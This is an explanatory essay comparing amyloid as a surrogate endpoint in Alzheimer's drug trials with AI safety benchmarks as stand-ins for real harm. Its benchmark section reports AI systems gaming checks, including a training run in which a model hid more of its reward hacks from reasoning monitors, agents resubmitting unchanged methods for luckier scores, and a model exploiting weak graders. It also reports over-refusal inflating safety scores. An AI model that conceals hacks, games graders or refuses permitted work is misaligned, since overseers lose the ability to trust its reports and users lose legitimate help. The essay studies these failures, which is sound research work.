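Before relying on a result, a developer should list how the tested models, tasks and settings differ from those in use. Medical journals expect a similar comparison. Sperling and colleagues reported that participants in the A4 trial were 94% white and averaged almost 17 years of education, and that too few were Black or Hispanic to represent the population.

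For a remedy meant to stop agents from cheating, the list might look like this:

| | In the test | In use | A test across the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small model trained to cheat | A large model that may have learned to cheat by itself | Try the remedy on saved copies of large models that cheated |
| Task | Short programming exercises | Projects lasting many hours | Run complete projects with known chances to cheat |
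| Setting | One agent | Teams of agents, some working for different people | Run the same projects with teams |
| Stage | Remedy applied to a finished model | Further training follows | Continue the training, then test again |

Testing every combination would be expensive, so the developer should begin with the difference most likely to make the remedy fail. But a guess about which difference that is can be wrong, as the results for Mythos Preview show. It is safer to run a small trial of each row, changing one thing at a time, and then a large trial across the difference that weakened the remedy most. Each trial needs an untreated copy under the same conditions, because a team may cheat more than a single agent even if the remedy works equally well in both. The models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, which is a separate problem.

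If the developer cannot test across the largest difference, it should limit its claim to the conditions it tested. Regulators do this with drugs. They approved lecanemab for early Alzheimer's but not for advanced dementia, because its trials enrolled people at the early stage.

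## Does removing amyloid help patients?

In January 2023, the FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid. In July, it granted ordinary approval because patients taking the drug in a large trial had declined more slowly. The January decision used amyloid as a surrogate outcome, so it was sound only if removing amyloid is likely to help patients. AI safety benchmarks stand in for real harm in much the same way, but amyloid has a longer record. More than twenty antibody trials have measured both amyloid and how patients fared.

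### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. *Informed decision‐making* gives his definition: testing whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid way of testing whether it changes the clinical outcome. For this to hold, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If Z is the treatment (drug or placebo), S the surrogate and T the clinical outcome, it is:

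P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's amyloid level, learning whether the patient got the drug or the placebo would not help the doctor predict how the patient will do.

A drug violates this condition if it also affects patients in some way other than through amyloid. For example, a drug might bring many more people down to a low amyloid level but also damage nerve cells directly, adding 20 percentage points to everyone's risk of getting much worse.

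| | Placebo (100 people) | Drug (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Low amyloid at the end of the trial | 20 | 70 |
| Risk of getting much worse with low amyloid | 20% | 40% |
| Risk of getting much worse with high amyloid | 50% | 70% |
| Number who get much worse | 44 | 49 |

In both groups, people with low amyloid do better than people with high amyloid. The drug lowers amyloid, yet five more people get much worse. Without the direct damage, only 29 of the treated people would have gotten much worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated.

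*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must improve the surrogate across its whole range, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The imaginary drug fails the third condition, which nobody can check by measuring amyloid alone because it depends on the drug's other effects.

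Some drugs have improved a surrogate measure and still harmed patients. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) mentions encainide and flecainide, heart drugs that the FDA approved using surrogates that turned out to be poor predictors. Both drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but in a later trial more people died on them than on placebo. Verubecestat may be an Alzheimer's example, since it reduced amyloid in spinal fluid but patients on the higher dose declined faster.

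Prentice's condition is hard to use in practice, as *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* acknowledges. One difficulty is that a treated and an untreated patient with the same amyloid level may differ in other ways. The treated patient may have started with heavy plaque and years of damage, while the untreated one never had much plaque. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that the condition ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. The condition can therefore rule out a good surrogate or accept a bad one.

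### Comparing patients and comparing trials

A marker is a good surrogate in a drug trial only if the drug's effect on the marker predicts the drug's benefit to patients. A marker can predict which patients will decline without meeting this condition.

Much of the evidence that removing amyloid helps comes from comparing patients within a trial. *Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis* grouped people with inherited Alzheimer's, from a trial of solanezumab and gantenerumab, by whether their amyloid fell, rose or stayed the same. Those whose amyloid fell declined more slowly than those whose amyloid rose. But the investigators had randomised people to drugs, not to changes in amyloid, and people whose amyloid falls may differ from the rest in other ways. Roche's gantenerumab trials had the same problem. Patients whose amyloid fell below the threshold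 for a positive scan declined more slowly, but Chen and colleagues report that they also tended to be older, lighter and at an earlier stage of the disease.

Comparing whole trials is better. Each trial measures how much the drug and placebo groups differ in amyloid and in decline, and randomisation makes both comparisons fair. If drugs that remove more amyloid also prevent more decline, researchers can use a new drug's effect on amyloid to predict its effect on decline.

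### Aducanumab

Such predictions can fail badly, as the antibody aducanumab shows. In 2015 Biogen began EMERGE and ENGAGE, two Phase 3 trials of the drug with the same design. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, they included 1,643 and 1,653 people with early Alzheimer's, respectively. Participants received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks, and the main measurement was the change in CDR-SB after 78 weeks.

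Six months after stopping both trials in March 2019, Biogen announced that the high dose had worked in EMERGE after all. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that people on the high dose had worsened by 1.35 points and people on placebo by 1.74, which is 22% less decline. In ENGAGE the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*

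Yet the drug removed plenty of amyloid in both trials. The high dose lowered it by 64.2 centiloids more than placebo in EMERGE and 53.5 more in ENGAGE (Santos and da Silva, 2026, *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*). If benefit were proportional to the amyloid removed, ENGAGE should have shown about five-sixths of EMERGE's benefit, or 0.33 points. Chance may explain much of the shortfall, since each trial's estimate had a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

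Biogen's researchers had two other explanations for the trials' different results. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* notes that more patients reached full dosing in EMERGE (29%) than in ENGAGE (22%), because the two trials enrolled at different rates and the company changed the dosing rules partway through. ENGAGE's high-dose group also happened to include a few people who declined extremely fast. Both explanations may be right, but the researchers looked for them after they knew which trial had failed. A fair analysis would require looking equally hard for good luck in EMERGE, such as fast decliners in its placebo group.

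The FDA's advisers recommended against the drug in November 2020. In June 2021 the agency granted it accelerated approval, a route it had not asked the advisers about. According to Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, the evidence linking amyloid to cognition at the time was limited and came from a fairly small cohort study, and there was no evidence on whether a larger effect on amyloid went with a larger effect on patients.

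Because Biogen dropped the confirmatory trial along with the drug in 2024, it is still unknown whether aducanumab helps patients.

### Points and percentages

The evidence is better for lecanemab and donanemab, because each slowed decline in a large randomised trial. The donanemab figures below are for patients whose scans showed low or medium amounts of tau, whom researchers expected to benefit more than patients with high tau.

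| CDR-SB results | Lecanemab (CLARITY AD, 18 months) | Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, 76 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 1.88 points |
| Worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.20 points |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.67) | 0.67 (0.40 to 0.95) |
| Difference as a share of the decline on placebo | 27% | 36% |
| Difference as a share of the 18-point scale | 2.5% | 3.7% |

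Supporters of the drugs usually cite how much they slow decline, which may be by around 25 to 35%, according to Hoffman's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*. Sceptics prefer to compare the benefit with the full range of the test scores. The psychiatrist Robert Howard put the benefits in trials of such drugs at around 2% of that range, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026).

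Both figures are correct, but the 27% divides the difference by the decline on placebo, while the other divides it by the full scale. That scale runs from no impairment to severe dementia, and hardly anyone crosses it in 18 months, so dividing by it makes even a large effect look small. If lecanemab had stopped the disease completely, the difference would have been 1.66 points, only 9% of the scale. But the 27% can sound large even when the untreated decline is small.

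The points come from doctors' ratings of six areas of life, such as memory and personal care, each scored 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Lecanemab's average benefit is slightly less than half a point, the smallest possible change in one area. If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab are in the same state after 18 months as those on placebo were after 13, a delay of about five months. For donanemab, the delay is about six months.

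Both drugs slowed decline by more than the 20% that Cummings and colleagues took as the smallest effect worth finding. But both fell short of the usual estimates of the smallest change that matters to a patient, which Santos and da Silva give as about 1 point on the CDR-SB for people with mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for those with mild dementia. Even a drug that stopped decline completely would have missed the 2-point threshold, because the placebo groups worsened by less than 2 points during the trials. To reach 1 point, lecanemab would have had to slow decline by 60%. Researchers also derived these thresholds from drugs that treat symptoms. Missing them therefore doesn't show that the drugs are worthless, but the trials also don't show that a typical patient would notice the benefit within 18 months.

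The drugs also have risks. The swelling form of ARIA affected 12.6% of treated people in the lecanemab trial and 24.0% in the donanemab trial, though most cases caused no symptoms.

### The Cochrane review and its critics

In April 2026, Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*. Francesco Nonino and his co-authors combined 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants. They called the effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial" and the effect on daily functioning "small at best".

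| Outcome at 18 months | Standardised difference in favour of the drugs (95% confidence interval) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition (ADAS-Cog) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16) | 9,895 |
| Severity of dementia (CDR-SB) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) | 8,053 |
| Daily functioning, general scale | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 3,478 |
| Daily functioning, complex tasks | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.32) | 1,252 |
| Daily functioning, scale for mild impairment | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) | 2,802 |

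A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which lets reviewers combine trials that used different versions of a test. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. The 0.12 for severity corresponds to about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB. The reviewers found benefits but judged most of them too small to matter. They also found brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 treated people, compared with 12 on placebo.

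The review also concluded that successfully removing amyloid did not seem to be associated with meaningful benefit, and that researchers should turn to other mechanisms. Its senior author, the neurologist Edo Richard, described an "absence of correlation between amyloid removal and clinical benefit" in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. In *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hardy, Selkoe and Cummings, asked Cochrane's editors to consider publishing a response or correcting the press materials. They complained mainly that the review had averaged results from drugs that clear amyloid with results from drugs that don't. Twelve of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested the antibodies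 now in use. The neuroscientist Bart De Strooper told reporters that the weak average was "simply the arithmetic consequence of mixing negative and positive studies together".

The review's own statistics support this complaint. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease* that about 67% of the variation in the CDR-SB results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance. When results differ this much, their average may not describe any of the drugs.

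Nonino and his co-authors published a reply in October alongside a critical letter from Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (*Letter to the editor*, 2026). They said that they had also analysed each of the seven drugs separately and that all seven fell below the thresholds for a meaningful effect. They added that gantenerumab and aducanumab, two of the older drugs, did remove amyloid. Several of the letter's signatories had taken fees from makers of the drugs, while Nonino and his co-authors declared no commercial conflicts. Drug companies had funded all 17 trials in the review.

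The reply is largely right about the size of the benefit. The review's conversion implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on the CDR-SB, which makes lecanemab's effect 0.19 standard deviations and donanemab's 0.28. These effects are about one and a half and two and a half times the pooled average, but they are still small, so leaving out the failed drugs raises the estimated benefit without making it large. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, a meta-analysis of only lecanemab, donanemab, aducanumab and gantenerumab, also found a modest average benefit.

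The critics are right that the review's average result cannot show what happens when a drug clears amyloid. Four of the seven drugs it covered removed no plaque or removed it incompletely. Santos and da Silva, who took no part in the review and otherwise think it careful, also note that it never analysed amyloid scans. Nonino and his co-authors cited an earlier analysis of 14 trials that found no clear relation between amyloid removal and cognition. But that analysis used data from April 2020 or before, so it could not include the main lecanemab and donanemab trials. The same group has since added newer trials and now estimates a small benefit.

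### Amyloid removed and decline prevented

That newer estimate is about 0.06 points on the CDR-SB for every 10 centiloids of amyloid removed. The table applies it to the large trials of antibodies that removed a lot of amyloid.

| Trial | Amyloid removed, compared with placebo (centiloids) | Expected benefit (CDR-SB points) | Observed benefit (CDR-SB points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 88 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
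| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 66 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Aducanumab high dose, EMERGE | 64 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 59 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 56 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Aducanumab high dose, ENGAGE | 54 | 0.32 | None |

The estimate drew on the donanemab, lecanemab and gantenerumab trials, so it should roughly agree with their results. But gantenerumab seemed to prevent less decline than lecanemab, even though it removed about as much amyloid and its trials ran longer, at 116 weeks, which gave any benefit more time to build up. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

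Some researchers explain such results by proposing that patients benefit only when their amyloid falls below about 20 to 30 centiloids, a level most people on gantenerumab did not reach. Chen and colleagues advise against this kind of analysis because it sorts trials by whether their results were statistically significant, which depends partly on how many people took part. For example, neither gantenerumab trial's result was significant on its own, but their combined result was.

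Ren and colleagues analysed a larger set of 23 trials, with 39 comparisons of an antibody dose with placebo. They fitted a line relating the effect on amyloid, measured on an older scale called SUVR, to the effect on the CDR-SB. The slope was 1.41 (95% credible interval 0.60 to 2.21). The line implies that a drug with no effect on amyloid would have almost no effect on patients, which should be true if amyloid is a good surrogate. A drug that lowered amyloid by 0.3 units, about what the stronger antibodies achieve, would prevent about 0.45 points of decline.

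The line predicts a new trial's result only roughly. Even if we knew the line's exact position, trials scatter around it so much that the new drug's true benefit could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is from less than half of lecanemab's effect to slightly more than donanemab's. The relation was also weaker when Ren and colleagues measured cognition with the ADAS-Cog, and they found no good evidence of a relation with the MMSE, a shorter test. For any single antibody, there were too few trials to say much.

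Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for Biogen, report a correlation of 0.78 between amyloid removal and benefit across dose groups. It rises to 0.84 without the high-dose group in ENGAGE. The 0.78 figure is the one to use, because a surrogate has to predict failures too.

All these comparisons are between trials, and randomisation only makes the groups within a trial alike. The antibodies that remove the most amyloid are mostly newer, and their trials enrolled people with early-stage disease and confirmed amyloid. These antibodies also tend to cause more ARIA, which can reveal to participants that they are on the drug. Any of these differences could make amyloid removal look more useful than it is.

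The calculation behind the 0.06 figure also assumes that a drug affects cognition only through amyloid, because it divides the benefit of being assigned to the drug by the amyloid the drug removed. This assumption is close to Prentice's condition, and it means the calculation cannot detect an effect through any other path.

Records of individual patients would allow better tests, but companies have restricted access to them. *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal* (Ackley, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) used newly available data on 815 people from the A4 trial. That trial tested solanezumab, which only slowed the build-up of amyloid, so it was a poor test of the effects of clearing it.

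Together, the trials make it likely that clearing plaque slightly slows decline in people with early symptoms. But measuring amyloid is still not a safe substitute for measuring how patients do, because the benefit is so small that a modest side effect could cancel it. The fitted line also comes only from antibody trials, so it may not hold for drugs that lower amyloid in other ways, such as BACE inhibitors.

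### Lecanemab after five years

Supporters of lecanemab argue that 18 months is too short to judge the drug and that a small early benefit grows. In November 2026 its makers, Eisai and Biogen, presented five-year results from people who continued in CLARITY AD after the blinded phase. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that these results are not yet published in full. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare treated patients with estimates from ADNI and BioFINDER, two studies of people outside the trial.

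| Less decline on lecanemab, CDR-SB | Compared with ADNI | Compared with BioFINDER |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 1.00 points | 1.42 points |
| After 5 years | 2.05 points | 2.54 points |

These benefits would be large enough for patients to notice. But the comparison between people taking lecanemab and people in outside studies was not randomised. Using a different outside study changes the five-year result by 0.49 points, more than the whole benefit in the randomised phase.

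People who volunteer for a drug trial, pass its health checks and keep coming back for infusions may also decline more slowly than others. The companies said that 351 of the 898 patients originally assigned to lecanemab stayed on it for the full five years. If patients who were getting worse were more likely to leave, and the analysis did not fully allow for this, the drug would look better each year even if its effect had stopped growing.

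If untreated patients kept declining at the placebo group's rate, they would lose about 5.5 points in five years, and a steady 27% slowing would reduce that loss by about 1.5 points. The reported gaps between treated and untreated patients are larger. The extra benefit may be real, because Alzheimer's speeds up as it advances, but patient selection would also widen the gap.

A stronger comparison uses the original randomized groups. People who took placebo in CLARITY AD could switch to lecanemab after 18 months, so researchers can compare an early start with a late one. Santos and da Silva report that early starters worsened 30% more slowly on the CDR-SB over 36 months (95% confidence interval 16% to 41%), and that late starters did not catch up. We would expect this if the drug changes the course of the disease. But after the first 18 months everyone knew they were on the drug, many people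 had not yet been followed for the full three years, and the analysis was exploratory.

The comparison also cannot show that the benefit keeps growing. Santos and da Silva describe a modelling study, co-written by a drug company employee, that found early starters declined faster in the extension than in the blinded phase, at about the rate of the original placebo groups. Patients might then keep the few months they had gained without gaining more. Santos and da Silva suggest testing this by randomised withdrawal, in which some treated patients switch to a placebo without knowing it. If those patients decline no faster than the ones who stay on lecanemab, continued treatment is adding little.

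## Do better benchmark scores mean less harm?

Researchers could test amyloid as a surrogate because many trials had measured both amyloid and patients' decline. But very few studies have measured both a model's safety benchmark score and what the model did after release.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and recorded how each one was built.

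| Feature | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Score safety mainly or only as pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Use single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 | 17% |

A pass-or-fail score gives an insult the same weight as working instructions for a bomb. A test made of single exchanges cannot detect a model that refuses at first and gives in after twenty messages. These figures show that someone has to check whether the scores predict broader behaviour. They don't prove that the scores are useless, because even a narrow, crude test may predict it.

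The scores also depend on details that have nothing to do with safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks and found that asking the same questions in multiple-choice form instead of open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. An intervention that raises a score by 10 points may therefore have no more effect than a change of format. The researchers had also planned to use a set of questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but then realised that the questions did not test a safety property. Few benchmark developers report how uncertain their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

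Some companies seem to put little weight on published benchmarks. Industry staff interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) said their safety evaluations inform important decisions, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks. Benchmark developers often got no feedback on how others used their benchmarks, so they had little chance to learn whether the scores predicted anything.

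### Weighting failures by how often they happen

A benchmark with equal numbers of questions on four subjects treats the four as equally common in real use. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

failures per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests on that subject

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024. The shares of real requests come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Two of their four printed results do not follow from the formula, so the table gives recalculated values next to the printed ones.

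| Subject | Requests refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Failures per 100,000 requests, recalculated | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 | about 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 | about 120 |

The errors change the ranking. Violence is the most common failure in the printed figures, but sexual content is the most common when the formula is applied correctly, by a factor of about six. The general point still holds, since refusal rates between 81% and 98% do not show the 800-fold difference in how often the model would fail.

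This matters when a developer has to choose between interventions. Suppose one halves the failures on violence and another halves the failures on sexual content. The first scores better on the benchmark because it raises the average refusal rate across the four subjects by 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the second. But the second prevents about 450 failures per 100,000 requests, compared with about 77 for the first.

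The formula works only if models refuse real requests as often as benchmark ones. That is doubtful, because benchmark requests may be more plainly harmful or more cleverly disguised. The formula also leaves out severity, though one bad answer to a suicidal person may do more damage than hundreds of obscene stories. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting by severity as well.

The researchers' second example is about teenagers who ask for help after a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often, 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure, since nobody observed the harm itself. A benchmark score alone could not have revealed the difference, because it doesn't measure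 how many people use the model.

### Safety scores that track general ability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. TruthfulQA, for example, is a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. A larger model does better on it because it knows more facts, even if it is no more honest. A developer can present such ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. Petrova and Burden (2026) note in *Pressure Reveals Character* that MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tempt the player to seek power and behave unethically, is an exception. More capable models tended to score worse on it.

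Later benchmarks try to separate honesty from knowledge. One of them, MASK, first establishes what a model believes and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, so more knowledge alone is not enough for a good score. In the MASK paper, models' honesty did not correlate with their general ability.

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which behaving well has a downside. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, with self-preservation the main exception. The researchers take this as evidence of a general alignment factor. General ability could explain part of the pattern, since the top scorers included some of the most capable models, but it cannot explain all of it, because Mistral Large 3 came last, below Mistral Small 3.2.

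*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. Agents with higher scores on knowledge tests tended to complete more of their tasks, but they did not consistently behave more safely. The paper also found a flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of an agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. Labelling every record unsafe earned a higher score than five of the models did.

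This can happen because of the scoring formula, known as F1, which gives no credit for correctly labelling a safe record. If 50 of 100 records are unsafe, labelling all of them unsafe finds every unsafe one and is right half the time:

F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 ÷ (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.67

A model that made careful but imperfect distinctions could easily score less. A filter that blocked everything would look good by the same measure.

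Safetywashing is mostly a problem when comparing different models. If a developer tests the same model with and without an intervention, its general ability is roughly the same in both tests unless the intervention changes it.

### Less talk of shortcuts, more silent shortcuts

Even in that kind of comparison, an intervention can change the measurement more than the behaviour. Google found a clear case by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward-hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

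| Measurement | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the finished solutions that go with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of all hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, but the finished solutions suggest that it increased.

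The 61% is a fall in the use of telltale words, not in the number of openly discussed hacks. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times early on, 112 times silently and 888 times openly, and that 63.6% of its hacks were open at the end. If the total rose by 26%, to 1,260, about 459 hacks would be silent and 801 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the telltale words. If open hacks had instead fallen by 61%, to 346, the total would have dropped to about 544, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in the signs of hacking.

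In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Its role in the 26% rise is less clear, because reinforcement learning can increase hacking without it. The run was also small and was not part of any production model.

The penalty violated Prentice's condition, because a given amount of talk about hacking meant more actual hacking in the penalised model than in an unpenalised one. Nobody could interpret the marker without knowing how the model had been trained. A drug that kept the scanner's tracer from binding to plaque would cause the same problem, because scans would look clean while the plaque remained. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

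### Gains on tests the developer never saw

An intervention can also reduce the exact behaviour a benchmark measures without reducing similar behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most parts of one benchmark, but elsewhere seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

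The usual safeguard is a held-out benchmark, a test hidden from the people or systems designing the intervention. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used one for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour. Teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduced one kind of misbehaviour in a small open model. The agents saw their scores on three to five other benchmarks, but not the test questions, and they never saw the held-out benchmark.

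The researchers measured progress on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these fractions across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

| Misbehaviour | Tests the agents worked on | Held-out test |
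|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to users' opinions in answers, feedback and personal disputes | Longer conversations built on a false premise |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | Three kinds of disguise | An unseen kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Instructions hidden in text, and attacks from an online game | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Text games and tests of harmful strategies | Other games from the same benchmark |
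| Deception | Lying under pressure | Other incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Reference letters and biographies | Stories about two people in various occupations |
| Privacy violation | Three tests of sharing personal information | Cases under EU data protection law, from one of the same benchmarks |
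| Reward hacking | Choosing a visible score over the real goal | Choosing points over ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Questions on many subjects, some unanswerable | Science questions |

For all ten, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect beyond the benchmarks they were tuned on, each held-out score would be as likely to fall as to rise, and all ten would rise about once in a thousand attempts. Some real improvement therefore almost certainly carried over to the held-out benchmarks.

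The held-out tests varied in difficulty, though. Those for power seeking and privacy came from benchmarks that the agents were already working on. The researchers also required every held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the original tests. They therefore never tested whether a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure would also stop it from lying on instruction, and it might not.

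Audits give a better idea of how much improvement remains after a larger change. In an audit, one AI model invents new conversations to provoke the misbehaviour, then scores the worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. For two kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers audited methods from the bottom to the top of the benchmark ranking.

| Average audit score, lower is safer | Deception | Prompt injection |
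|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method for prompt injection moved the model 86% of the way from its original score to a perfect 1. For deception, the figure was only about 28%, although the best deception method had closed 82% of the gap on its own benchmarks. The two scales differ, but the lower figure suggests that much of the deception gain did not carry over from those benchmarks.

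Benchmark scores separated poor methods from decent ones but barely distinguished decent methods from the best. The method at the bottom of the deception ranking had a slightly positive benchmark score, yet it left the model worse than no training would have. Results appear to level off above the middle of the range, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each misbehaviour and may have missed a slow improvement.

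### Optimising a single benchmark

The agents did much worse when they had only one benchmark to work on. In one experiment, a team closed 70.9% of the gap on its prompt injection benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, which the team had not seen, and made the model worse on a third, also unseen (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the benchmark it was tuned for. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three unseen benchmarks, the average change was close to zero. A developer who reported only the first set of figures would have shown that the training improved scores on the benchmark it was tuned for, but not that it prevents harm.

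Models could score well by refusing more often. The researchers had limited how often a model could refuse harmless requests, and on two of the three benchmarks, methods that exceeded this limit scored far higher than those that stayed within it. On one of those benchmarks, they closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods within the limit. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

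The same thing happened when agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a larger model. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests.

The checks for other side effects were weaker. Methods had to avoid a clear drop in scores for mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The samples were so small that a method usually failed only if it lost more than about 11 to 13 points. A drug trial that could detect only severe side effects would have the same weakness.

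Luck also inflates scores when developers try many methods. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A developer who tests 150 variants and reports the best one gets some of the same benefit without cheating. This does not inflate the held-out result if the developer chooses the variant before looking at that result.

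None of these tests measured harm in real use. The researchers also did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training, which a developer might well do before release.

### Predictions before release

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later behaviour, such as what a model does once people are using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict such behaviour. One of its examples is a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. High scores therefore don't guarantee safe answers, but they could still be informative, since models with lower scores might have done worse.

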